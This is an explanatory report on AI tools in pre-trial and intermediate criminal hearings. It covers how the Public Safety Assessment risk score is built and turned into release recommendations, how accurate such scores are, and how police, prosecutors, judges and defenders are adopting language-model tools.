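# AI in pre-trial and intermediate criminal hearings: the tools, their accuracy and defendants' rights

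## What is decided before trial, and where AI enters

Pre-trial hearings are the court sittings between an arrest and a trial. At these hearings a judge decides whether the police had grounds for the arrest, whether the accused waits for trial in jail or at home, whether the charges can go forward, and which evidence the trial court will hear. Police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges now use AI systems in this work. Some are scoring sheets, in use for decades, that estimate how likely a defendant is to return to court. Others are language models, which produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT.

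Most criminal cases end before trial. In the United States, more than nine in ten convictions follow a guilty plea, so a judge's scrutiny of a typical case comes mostly at pre-trial hearings.

### The first hearing

Usually within a day or two of an arrest, a judge has to decide whether there were grounds for it and whether to hold the person until trial or release them. Depending on the place, lawyers call this hearing an initial appearance, an arraignment or a bail hearing. This report uses "first hearing" for all of them.

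The US standard for arrest is probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to believe the person committed a crime. This is far less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a conviction needs, and the facts need not even make guilt more likely than not. In Gerstein v. Pugh (1975), the Supreme Court held that a judge must make this finding promptly for anyone whom the police arrested without a warrant and are keeping in custody, and in 1991 it set 48 hours as the usual limit. The Court also allowed the judge to decide on paper, relying on hearsay, without the accused present. The judge often reads an officer's written statement and decides whether the facts in it, taken as true, are enough. Nobody cross-examines the officer, so the judge will probably not learn of any mistake in the statement that day.

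The choice between release and detention is harder because defendants are presumed innocent until the prosecution proves them guilty. A judge therefore cannot detain someone before trial as a punishment, or because the person looks guilty. Pre-trial detention needs another justification, usually a risk that the person would flee, commit another offence or interfere with witnesses. US federal law started from the risk of flight. Under the Bail Reform Act of 1966, judges had to presume release, on the lightest conditions that would bring the defendant back to court. Congress added public safety in 1984, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1987 in United States v. Salerno. Judges have to predict both risks, which is how statistical prediction entered the courtroom.

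A judge typically bases the forecast on only the charge, the arrest statement, a criminal record and, where the county runs a pretrial services office, a short report by staff who have interviewed the defendant and checked the answers with a reference or two. The judge also has little time to weigh this information. Federal courts reviewing the bail system for minor offences in Harris County, Texas, found that hearings often lasted seconds and rarely more than a few minutes.

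People detained before trial can lose their jobs and homes within weeks. Detention can also affect the outcome of the case, because someone jailed on a minor charge may be able to go home at once by pleading guilty but would have to stay in jail to fight the charge. The economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang measured these effects in a 2018 study of Philadelphia and Miami, where defendants were assigned to lenient or strict bail judges more or less by chance. Among defendants whose release depended on which judge they got, release cut the probability of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer pleaded guilty, and made them more likely to have a formal job afterwards. It also led to more missed court dates and new arrests before trial. Judges' mistakes in detaining people don't come to light the way mistaken releases can, because nobody learns what a detained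 defendant would have done outside.

### The intermediate hearing

Many Latin American and European systems add an intermediate hearing between the investigation and the trial. A judge reviews the charges, rules on evidence and decides whether the case goes to trial. The emphasis on each of these tasks varies by country.

Mexico's National Code of Criminal Procedure divides the intermediate stage into a written part and an oral one. It begins when the prosecutor files the accusation, which sets out the facts, the offence, the sentence requested and all the evidence the prosecution means to use. The defence gets access to that evidence and can answer in writing, pointing out defects and offering evidence of its own. Some weeks later the two sides appear at the *audiencia intermedia* before the control judge, who supervises the case up to trial. They can agree to treat certain facts as proven,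 and they argue about the rest. The judge excludes evidence that is irrelevant, repetitive or obtained by the authorities in violation of fundamental rights. The hearing ends with an order opening the trial, which lists the charges, the agreed facts and the admitted evidence. Judges who took part in the earlier stages may not sit at the trial, so the trial judges are new to the case and, with few exceptions, hear only what the order lists.

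In Guatemala, the intermediate stage focuses mainly on the charge. Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, the judge decides whether the investigation gives enough basis to try the accused, given the probability that they took part in the offence, and can close the case if it does not. The parties offer their evidence at a separate hearing a few days later.

Common-law countries spread the same work over several hearings. At a preliminary hearing, which many US states hold for serious charges, the prosecution has to show probable cause again, this time usually with live witnesses whom the defence can question. At a suppression hearing, the defence asks the judge to exclude evidence, such as a confession or the results of a search, arguing that the police obtained it unlawfully. At a case-management hearing, such as the plea and trial preparation hearing in the Crown Court of England and Wales,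 the judge takes the plea, sets a timetable and identifies what the two sides dispute.

A first hearing may be decided on a two-page file, but by a suppression hearing the file may include hours of body-camera video, phone records and interview transcripts collected over months. Forecasting tools matter mostly at the first hearing. Tools that read and write documents matter at every stage, and more as the file grows.

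### A score and a language model

Officials use the word AI for very different things. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) uses a definition that excludes no system for being too simple. By that definition, most AI in US criminal justice at the time was conventional statistics, typically regression, which estimates how strongly each of several facts is associated with an outcome. Agencies were only beginning to deploy systems that generate text.

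A risk score, the older kind of tool, is a number or label estimating how likely a released defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. A formula calculates it from a fixed list of facts about the person, so the same facts always give the same score. A language model builds text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation based on patterns in an enormous body of earlier writing. That continuation may be false, and the text is equally fluent whether or not it is true.

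A language model can cite cases or quotations that do not exist, in flawless legal format. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) recount a judge's story about a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake. The judge did not know which tool it was, so the story gives no error rate for any product. Legal publishers connect their AI tools to databases of real cases, which makes invented cases less likely, but Jaitley and colleagues point out that it is harder to stop a tool from misdescribing what a real case decided.

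Errors in risk scores and errors in AI-generated text need different checks. A score can only be right or wrong over a group, because some people with a high score would have come to court anyway and nobody can say for certain which ones. A lawyer can find an error in a particular sentence of a text by checking it against the video or the law report, but may not have either at a first hearing.

### Four kinds of tool, and how far they have spread

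*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) sorts the field by function, from prediction and surveillance to staff training. For the hearings, it is simpler to sort tools by who uses them and what they bring before the judge. That gives four groups: risk scores, text that police and prosecutors write with AI, assistants for judges, and tools for defenders. Police use facial recognition, licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors earlier. If one of these leads to an arrest, it usually appears at the first hearing as a line in the officer's statement.

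Nobody has a good count of any of the four. Warren and colleagues say comprehensive data on adoption are limited. In StateScoop's *New ‘Justice AI Tracker’ watches how police, courts are using AI*, Andrea Headley said there was no reliable, up-to-date way to see where such tools are in use. Her lab at Georgetown University has begun to log them in the 100 largest US cities. Most of the existing figures are American.

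Risk scores are the oldest and most widespread group of tools. They are used at the first hearing, when the judge decides whether to release the defendant. A local table called a decision framework converts the score into a recommendation, which the judge is free to reject. These scores grew out of the Manhattan Bail Project of 1961, whose staff interviewed defendants about their ties to the community and recommended release for those who seemed likely to return. According to the University of Oxford's *United States of America* (2026), an entry in an atlas of AI in criminal justice, all 50 states now use some form of pre-trial risk assessment, and the federal courts have their own instrument.

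Pre-trial risk assessments are probably not used in every US state, and the states that use them don't necessarily do so in every courthouse. Around 2020, eleven states used one of the common national instruments statewide, and 178 counties elsewhere had adopted one, out of more than 3,000 counties nationwide. Several other states had built their own. In North Carolina, 18 of the 100 counties reported using a risk assessment in a 2023 survey, according to the UNC School of Government. As a result, when two people are arrested on the same charge in neighbouring counties, only one of their judges may see a risk score.

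AI-written police text bears on the other question at the first hearing, whether there were grounds for the arrest, because the officer's account is often all the judge has. The best-known product is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon. It transcribes the camera's audio and drafts the narrative part of the report, which the officer must review, edit and approve. The University of Oxford lists police in Lafayette, Indiana; Tampa, Florida; and Campbell, California, among the adopters. *What AI means for the future of policing* (Axios, 2026) also describes pilots from California to Hawaii, including one in San Francisco that covers citations and lower-level cases. In Michigan, a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

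None of this amounts to a national rate, and the one percentage in circulation is a poor substitute. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83% of agencies at an April 2026 roundtable had formally deployed at least one AI tool of any kind. Only thirteen agencies attended, all by invitation, and Microsoft hosted the event and helped pay for it. No whole number of thirteen agencies comes to 83% (eleven would be 85%), so the figure may be a share of the people in the room. It also does not show how widely small departments use AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, roughly three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and very few technical staff to assess such a product.

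Prosecutors use language models to summarise precedents and draft motions, the written requests that a judge rules on at suppression and other hearings. In September 2025 the University of Oxford described this as early adoption but gave no count. The same entry reports that the maker of PROSECUTORbyKarpel, a case-management program, claims more than 600 prosecutors' offices as users. Since August 2024, a partnership with another company, NiCE, has allowed those offices to add AI features to their case files, but how many have done so is unknown.

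In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 responded. Of those, 38.4% had never used an AI tool in their work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30.0%. Only 1.8% (two judges) used AI to draft documents for the case record, such as orders and opinions, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions.

Thirty-one of the 112 judges in the sample were bankruptcy judges, who do not try criminal cases, and judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Magistrate judges are the most relevant group because they conduct most first hearings in federal court. Of the 32 who answered, four used AI daily and twelve never used it. The share using it daily was higher than among the other kinds of trial-level judge, but with numbers that small the difference could easily be chance.

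State courts handle the great majority of criminal cases, but the evidence on their use of AI is weaker. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) reports on a survey of 116 judges and court staff, conducted with the National Center for State Courts. Just over 10% said their court had built AI into its operations, and another 17% expected it to within a year. Individual use was much more common, with about half of the judges and law clerks using AI for legal research. Most users in the full sample relied on public tools such as ChatGPT. The institute belongs to a company that sells legal AI, so a second source would be useful, although the low figure for courts does not help sell its products. A year earlier, Thomson Reuters (2025) reported that 17% of court professionals worked in courts that used generative AI. That question was about use and the later one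 about integration, so the two figures do not show a decline.

Defenders mostly use AI to review evidence, so their tools come into use after the first hearing, once the prosecution has handed over its recordings. The University of Oxford cites an estimate that one officer's body camera produces about seven hours of video a month. Programs such as JusticeText and Reduct transcribe the footage and mark moments that could decide a suppression hearing, such as a suspect asking for a lawyer. Kentucky's public defence agency uses JusticeText, as do defender offices in Harris County, Texas, and Santa Cruz County, California. Virginia's agency signed a contract for it after a 2021 pilot with more than 100 lawyers, investigators and support staff. Colorado's state defender uses Reduct. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, 100 public defenders received CoCounsel, a research and drafting assistant built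 on a language model. Neither Kentucky nor Miami-Dade could afford access for all of its defenders.

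## How a risk score is built and becomes a recommendation

The best-documented risk score in US courts is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions give to judges at the first hearing. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy that Arnold Ventures now manages, developed it in 2013. The formula is public, so anyone with a defendant's record can calculate the scores by hand and see which parts of the final recommendation come from statistics and which from local officials.

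### From past cases to points

Developers usually build such a tool from records of past first hearings, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). They look up which defendants later missed court or were arrested again, then fit a statistical model that links those outcomes to facts known at the hearing. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study for New Mexico's courts, reports that the PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions. They kept nine facts and gave more points to those more strongly linked to the outcome. The formula reflects only people who were released before trial.

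The nine facts are the defendant's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, failures to appear in the past two years, older failures to appear, and any earlier sentence of 14 days or more in jail or prison. Race, sex, jobs, addresses and family are not on the list. Staff fill in the answers from court, jail and police databases and may not use anything the defendant tells them.

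The software uses these answers to calculate two scores and a yes/no flag. *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), defines them for the courts that APPR helps to use the tool. The first score is for failure to appear, meaning that the person misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. The second is for any new arrest during release, including a citation without custody. The flag is for a new arrest on a violent charge. The points below come from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

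| Fact in the record | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
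| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Failures to appear in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence of 14 days or more | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Four or more points in the last column raise the violence flag. The other two totals convert to scores from 1 to 6:

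| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| New-arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

The bands are uneven because the developers merged point totals with outcomes they could not tell apart, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the tool in Multnomah County, Oregon. People with three failure-to-appear points had about the same outcomes as people with four, so both groups get a score of 4.

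Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) forbids staff to do the calculation by hand, to avoid mistakes, even though the arithmetic is easy. It also requires the report to show all nine answers next to the three results, so a defence lawyer who has the report can redo the calculation in a minute.

### A worked example

Suppose police have just arrested a 21-year-old on a non-violent charge. He has another charge pending, missed one court date in the past year, and has no convictions.

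On the failure-to-appear scale, he gets 1 point for the pending charge and 2 for the missed date, and these 3 points convert to a score of 4. On the new-arrest scale, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the missed date, and these 6 points also convert to a score of 4. He has 1 point on the violence scale. A violent current charge would raise that to 3, one short of the 4 points needed for a flag, but a 20-year-old with the same record and a violent charge would be flagged.

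The new-arrest score may look high for somebody with no convictions. By comparison, a 40-year-old with a misdemeanour conviction, a felony conviction and a past prison term, but no open case or missed court dates, has 4 points and a score of 3. Most of the difference comes from the pending charge, an unproven accusation that adds more points than any other item on the new-arrest scale.

Suppose the 21-year-old missed his court date because a clerk sent the notice to the wrong address. Without the missed date, he has 1 failure-to-appear point, and that score falls from 4 to 2. His new-arrest points fall from 6 to 5, but both totals are in the same band, so his new-arrest score stays at 4.

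The correction may never change the score. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff ignore a warrant for a missed court date only if the court cancels it the day it is issued. If the judge learns about the wrong address and cancels the warrant a week later, the missed date still counts. Staff can tell the next judge what happened, but the 21-year-old's score stays at 4.

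### The same scores in different places

The PSA's scoring is the same everywhere, but each place that uses it has its own decision framework, usually a grid with one score along each side and a level of release or supervision in each box.

New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps, and staff use the grid only at the ninth. The earlier steps deal with certain charges, scores of 6, the violence flag and defendants with two earlier arrests still pending. If none of those applies, a 4 on both scales leads to "pretrial monitoring level 2", which means one phone call and one meeting a month. With the clerk's error corrected, the 21-year-old gets the same level.

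The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* assigns intensive supervision, with two calls and two meetings a month, to a defendant who scores 4 on both scales. Correcting the clerical error moves the defendant to standard supervision, with half as many contacts, but makes no difference in New Jersey's table. The New Orleans grid is undated, and the city's criminal court issued a new bench card for judges in June 2024, so the current grid may differ.

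Other places make different recommendations. The table adds the grids of two neighbouring Californian counties, Calaveras (Superior Court of Calaveras County, *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*) and Tuolumne (2024), and the statewide standard in Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework* (2018). It also includes a rule that Dane County, Wisconsin, once used, as described in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021). Dane County recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or more, and otherwise a signature bond, which is a promise to return with no payment up front.

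| Framework | With the missed date (4 and 4) | Without it (2 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey Courts | Level 2: one call and one meeting a month | Same |
| City of New Orleans | Level 4: two calls and two meetings a month | Level 3: one of each |
| Superior Court of Calaveras County | Level 1, the lowest of three | Same |
| Tuolumne County | Level 2 | Same |
| Utah Courts | Level 2: two phone contacts a month | Same |
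| Dane County, former rule | Signature bond | Same |

The charge can matter more than either score. If the 21-year-old's new charge in New Jersey were for carrying a handgun without a permit, a later step would raise him from level 2 to level 3, with contact every other week. If it were for possessing an assault firearm, the recommendation would be "No Release Recommended" regardless of his scores.

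### COMPAS and tools that use an interview

COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe (now Equivant), uses a much longer list of inputs. Staff fill in a questionnaire from records and an interview with the defendant. The version that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 had 137 questions, on topics such as schooling, work, drug use and friends' arrests. The software uses the answers to calculate scores on several scales, including one for pre-trial release and others for general and violent reoffending.

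Northpointe has published the outline of the violence scale but not its weights. The scale is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking court conditions, and problems with work and education. The company converts the total into a rank from 1 to 10 against a reference group and labels ranks of 8 to 10 "high". A rank of 8 therefore means that a person scored higher than roughly 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

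*AI in Law Enforcement*, by the US privacy research group EPIC, treats pre-trial tools in general as black boxes. That description fits COMPAS, whose secrecy a Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged in court, but the PSA's weights have been published online for years. The two tools also differ in which factors lower a score. EPIC repeats an example from ProPublica's investigation in which a man who molested a child may come out as low risk because he has a job, while a homeless person with a conviction for public drunkenness comes out as high risk.

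The federal courts' own instrument, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), also counts employment and home ownership. It adds up points for eleven items, including education, drug problems and citizenship. The instrument is changing too, and Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Advancing Evidence-Based Decision Making in Pretrial Services* (2024) includes an article on options for revising it.

Until 2023, Multnomah County used a modified, eight-item version of Virginia's instrument, which required officers in the jail to ask each defendant three questions. Lovins and Magnuson report that research supported the tool's predictions, but the interviews limited how many assessments the officers could finish, and judges wanted scores for as many people as possible. The county switched to the PSA on June 1, 2023, and could then screen every adult booked into the jail.

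The drawback of that coverage is that nothing good in a defendant's present life can lower the score. A new job, a settled address or a parent in the courtroom would have counted in a defendant's favour in the Manhattan Bail Project of 1961. Under the PSA, a defence lawyer has to raise them separately, and there may not be one at the hearing.

### Why the formulas are so simple

The PSA, the federal instrument and Virginia's are all weighted sums. The developers used data to choose the weights, but the tools do not learn from new cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues attribute this to accountability, since governments tend to prefer fixed, known rules for decisions about people because officials have to be able to explain them. Practical reasons probably matter as well. A court employee can run the tool on data the court already holds, and two employees scoring the same record should get the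 same answer. With only nine facts, there are also fewer patterns for a complicated model to find.

Fixed weights go out of date, though, and they may never have suited a particular place. Severson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Bernalillo County, which contains Albuquerque, that found almost no relationship between the age items and new arrests. A 21-year-old there still gets two points for his age. Without those points, the defendant in the worked example would have a new-arrest score of 3 instead of 4.

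Fixed rules are also hard to improve using the data they generate. Everyone with the same record gets the same flag, so nobody can observe how a defendant with that record would have fared without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to overcome this for the violence flag, using data from 1,891 Dane County cases and a method that changes a rule only when the change is very unlikely to make things worse. When they gave fairly little weight to avoiding a new violent arrest, the method supported flagging fewer people. When they gave it a lot of weight, the method kept the existing rule.

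### Records that software cannot read, and records that are wrong

A score's accuracy is limited by the criminal record it is based on, and US criminal records are scattered across thousands of agencies. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where the state's software could not produce a score for people with certain out-of-state records because it could not read them. The researchers do not know how many people this affected, but believe the share was not huge. Judges in the trial decided these cases on paper, without a hearing, so when there was no score they had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever they looked up themselves.

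When staff can see an out-of-state entry but can't interpret it, the scoring manual generally favours the defendant. If they can't tell whether an old charge is still pending, they leave it out. If they can't tell whether a conviction was for a felony, they normally count it as a misdemeanour. If the 21-year-old's pending charge were in another state and the entry were unclear, he would score 3 on both scales, and in New Orleans he would move from intensive supervision to the second-lowest level. Someone who has recently moved can therefore score lower than a lifelong resident with the same history. ProPublica found that some COMPAS scores also missed prison terms from other states.

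Doubtful local entries usually count against the defendant. A missed date counts even if the court has no record that the summons arrived. It also counts if the defendant was in hospital, because the only evidence at that stage is often the defendant's own account. If two cases are due before the same judge at the same hour, missing that hour counts as two failures to appear. That last rule would raise both of the 21-year-old's scores to 5. New Orleans's grid would then recommend a detention hearing, and Dane County's old rule would have recommended cash bail instead of a signature bond.

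These rules vary by place. Places that had already tested the PSA locally may keep using the 2020 edition of the manual (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2022), while newer users follow the 2022 edition.

An accurate record can mislead too. The manual counts a sentence of "time served" as a sentence to incarceration if it was for 14 days or more. Someone who spends three weeks in jail on a misdemeanour charge and then pleads guilty to go home can get three new-arrest points if arrested again: one for the conviction and two for the sentence. Someone released on the same charge, whose case the prosecutor later dropped, would get none. Because detention makes guilty pleas more likely, one judge's decision to detain can raise the score that the next judge sees.

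Few places seem to check how often staff enter the wrong answers. In San Francisco, a nonprofit called SF Pretrial scored 8,134 assessments in 2025, and the sheriff's office reviewed 22 of them. It judged them 98% accurate, against a city target of 85%. The San Francisco Superior Court objected in its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) that this was far too few and put the margin of error at 20 to 21 percentage points. David Mauroff, who runs the nonprofit, told Mission Local (2026) that it had beaten the city's target.

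The court was moving the work to the probation department at the time and had an interest in finding fault. Its margin of error is also too wide, because the formula assumes an even split and the result was close to 100%. But the objection is basically right. Even if all 22 assessments had been perfect, up to 13% of the rest, or about 1,000 people a year, could plausibly have had an error. The 98% probably refers to individual entries rather than whole assessments, because 98% of 22 is not a whole number. Four wrong entries out of 198 would give that figure, and they could belong to four different defendants.

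### What "high risk" means in numbers

Calaveras County prints a success rate beside each score on its grid. People with a failure-to-appear score of 4 have a 73% chance of coming to court, and those with a 6, the worst possible score, still have a 65% chance. On the new-arrest scale, 68% of people with a 4 and 47% of those with a 6 stay free of arrest. New Jersey's framework gives no percentages, and a 6 on either scale leads to a preliminary recommendation against release.

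Printing the percentages is better than printing only a colour, but they may not match the county's own rates. Tuolumne County's grid has the same percentages as Calaveras's, which suggests that both copied them from the tool's national studies. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a place new to the PSA won't know its own rates until it has collected data. In the two New Mexico districts that Severson and colleagues could analyse, 48.5% of people with the highest failure-to-appear score made their court dates, well below the 65% on the Californian grids.

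The percentages also depend on what counts as failure. The PSA's new-arrest score covers any arrest or citation for an offence that could bring jail time, whether or not a prosecutor files charges. A dispute in San Francisco shows how much the definition matters. The sheriff's office reported that 94% of SF Pretrial's clients in 2025 had no new court charge and no probation or parole violation. The San Francisco Superior Court counted arrests and found none in 69.5% of cases. The court's figure is probably somewhat too low because it assumed that clients stayed with the program until their cases closed, but most of the gap likely comes from the definition. A judge who hears "risk of new criminal activity" may picture something closer to new charges, but the score predicts arrests.

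### Policy inside the framework

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's guide recommends that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and pretrial staff agree together on which level goes in each box of the grid, what the levels involve and which colours to use. They usually do this before they have any local results. Budgets also affect these choices. Utah Courts' *Decision-Making Frameworks (DMFs) by County* explains that each county's framework depends on the supervision it can offer, and lists seven counties with their own versions.

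Legislatures sometimes set the recommendation themselves. A New Jersey law of June 2022 requires pretrial staff to recommend no release for certain gun charges, and New Jersey Courts (2022) rewrote the framework to match. According to Utah Courts, a charge on the state's "Hold or Max" list moves a defendant from release without conditions to the strictest of the five supervision levels. Utah Courts define that level in Weber County's version as detention wherever the statute allows it. Arizona Courts also apply a list of charges and the violence flag before anyone consults the grid.

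These rules exist because the PSA takes almost no account of how serious the current charge is. A 30-year-old with a clean record and a murder charge gets the lowest possible score on both scales. There is also no violence flag, because a violent charge is worth only two of the four points required for one. Most judges would not treat such a person as an ordinary low-risk case, and few communities would want them to.

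The PSA's own backers oppose automatic increases for serious charges. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research and Arnold Ventures, argues that judges should weigh a serious charge case by case and that built-in increases undermine the research behind the score. It also tells users to remove detention and cash bail from their grids, because a person should lose their liberty only after a hearing with full legal protections. It asks them to stop using orange and red as well, since those colours can alarm judges needlessly. New Jersey's November 2024 framework still has the increases, the recommendations against release, and the orange and red boxes.

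The backers' argument against detention boxes seems stronger than the one about charges. A score describes how similar people behaved after release, and it cannot establish that no condition of release would be enough for this defendant. A judge with a few minutes per case may welcome a written rule about charges, but the judge receives that rule and a statistical estimate as one recommendation. In Utah, according to Imai, Shin and colleagues, the judge's printout shows the scores, the nine answers, the events behind them and the recommendation together.

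Multnomah County separates risk scores from release decisions more than most jurisdictions do. Its judges use the scores only after deciding to release someone on conditions, to set how closely staff will monitor that person. The county calculates the violence flag for research but leaves it off the report because officials thought it might misinform judges.

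## How often the scores are wrong, and for whom

A risk score is wrong when it marks someone as high risk who would have come to court and not been arrested again (a false positive), or marks someone as low risk who then misses court or is arrested again (a false negative). Researchers look for both errors in validation studies, which compare defendants' scores with what happened after release in a few thousand closed cases. A tool that predicts well in one county may do badly in the next, because courts keep different records and release different people. Counties that adopt the PSA are therefore supposed to run a validation study on their own cases and repeat it every few years.

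### How well the scores rank people

Most validation studies report the AUC first. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who came every time, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the defendant who missed court always has the higher score.

An AUC of 0.65 means that the score puts about 65 of 100 such pairs in the right order, not that 65% of defendants get the right label. The AUC involves no labels, because it covers every possible cut-off between "low" and "high" at once. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine* that researchers use it so widely because they don't have to choose a cut-off, which would mean deciding which mistakes are worse.

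A 2021 systematic review by Sarah Desmarais and colleagues covered six pre-trial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Sentencing tools do about as well, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The scores are better than chance, but when one person goes on to have the predicted outcome, such as rearrest, and another doesn't, the tools rank the two the wrong way round roughly three times in ten.

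In newer studies of the PSA, some AUCs are within that range and others are below it. The table gives AUCs from Severson and colleagues' study of two New Mexico judicial districts, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024), and *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025).

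| Study | Cases | Missed court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severson and colleagues, two New Mexico districts | 10,872 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Severson and Ferguson, Bernalillo County | 22,387 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Zottola and colleagues, Pennington County | 4,570 | 0.55 | 0.63 | – |

Pennington County had not recorded violent arrests consistently, so the flag could not be tested there. The county's 0.55 for predicting missed court dates is unusually low. Zottola and colleagues list twelve earlier validations of the PSA, and its prediction of missed court dates was rated at least "fair" in all of them.

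Those adjectives are not very informative, though. The Bernalillo County study calls an AUC between 0.64 and 0.71 "good", but the 2025 study, from the same university research centre and citing the same benchmarks, calls it "fair".

Combining places can also make a tool look slightly more accurate. The combined New Mexico figure for missed court is 0.713, higher than for either district alone (0.704 and 0.700). Defendants in one district had higher scores on average and missed court more often, so the combined figure partly measures which district a case came from.

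### What a particular score means

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a tool gave each defendant an accurate percentage risk and someone halved them all, the AUC would stay the same, but every number the judge sees would be wrong. Calibration measures whether the percentages are right, for example whether people given a 10% risk have the outcome about 10% of the time. A judge deciding about one person needs this more than a ranking, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report a measure of it.

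The PSA gives no percentage, so the practical test is whether people with the same score have similar outcomes everywhere. They don't, even at the low end of the scale. Among people with the lowest failure-to-appear score, 90% made all their court dates in the two New Mexico districts and about 89% in Bernalillo County, but only 67% in Pennington County. That is close to the 63% for people who scored 4 in the New Mexico districts.

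A local validation can fix this cheaply, because the county can print its own percentages next to the scores. The percentages become accurate, but the tool gets no better at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. Accurate percentages may be good enough for missed court dates and new arrests in general, which are fairly common, but they are not good enough for violence.

### Why most violence flags are wrong

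Very few released defendants are arrested again for violence, so even a fairly accurate tool is usually wrong when it flags a defendant as likely to be arrested for violence.

Suppose a court releases 10,000 people and 300 of them (3%) are later arrested for violence. If a tool flags 40% of those 300 and 10% of the other 9,700, it flags 120 people correctly and 970 wrongly. Of the 1,090 people flagged, 11% are arrested for violence.

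The same flag would be right much more often if the outcome were more common. If 20% of the 10,000 people had a new arrest, it would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 800, so half of its flags would be right.

Overall accuracy does not help here either. The flag in the illustration classifies 88.5% of people correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would be correct for 97%.

The real figures are similar. The catch rates below are calculated from the two New Mexico studies, which report how many people were flagged and how many in each group had a new violent arrest.

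| | Illustration | Two New Mexico districts | Bernalillo County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,872 | 22,387 |
| New violent arrest | 3% | about 6% | 4.8% |
| Flagged | 1,090 | 1,388 | 3,785 |
| Violent arrests that the flag caught | 40% | about 28% | about 31% |
| Others wrongly flagged | 10% | about 12% | about 16% |
| Flags that were right | 11% | 12.7% | 8.7% |

Both real flags are worse than the invented one at distinguishing people who are later arrested for violence from those who aren't. They are right about as often only because violent arrests were more common in these cases than in the illustration. About seven in ten of the people with a new violent arrest had no flag.

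The flag does have some predictive value. In the two districts, 4.7% of people without a flag had a new violent arrest, and flagged people were nearly three times as likely to have one.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how good a flag would have to be. In the illustration, the odds of a violent arrest before anyone looks at the flag are 300 to 9,700, or about 1 to 32. The flag lands on 40% of people who will have a violent arrest and 10% of those who won't, which gives it a likelihood ratio of four. Multiplying the odds by four gives about 1 to 8, so about one flag in nine is correct.

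For the flag to be right half the time, its likelihood ratio would have to be about 32, which would bring the odds to 1 to 1. If 5% of people had a violent arrest, the ratio would have to be 19, and if 2% did, 49. Pollanen puts the ratios of existing tools at between 2 and 6. The two New Mexico flags have ratios of about 2.4 and 1.9.

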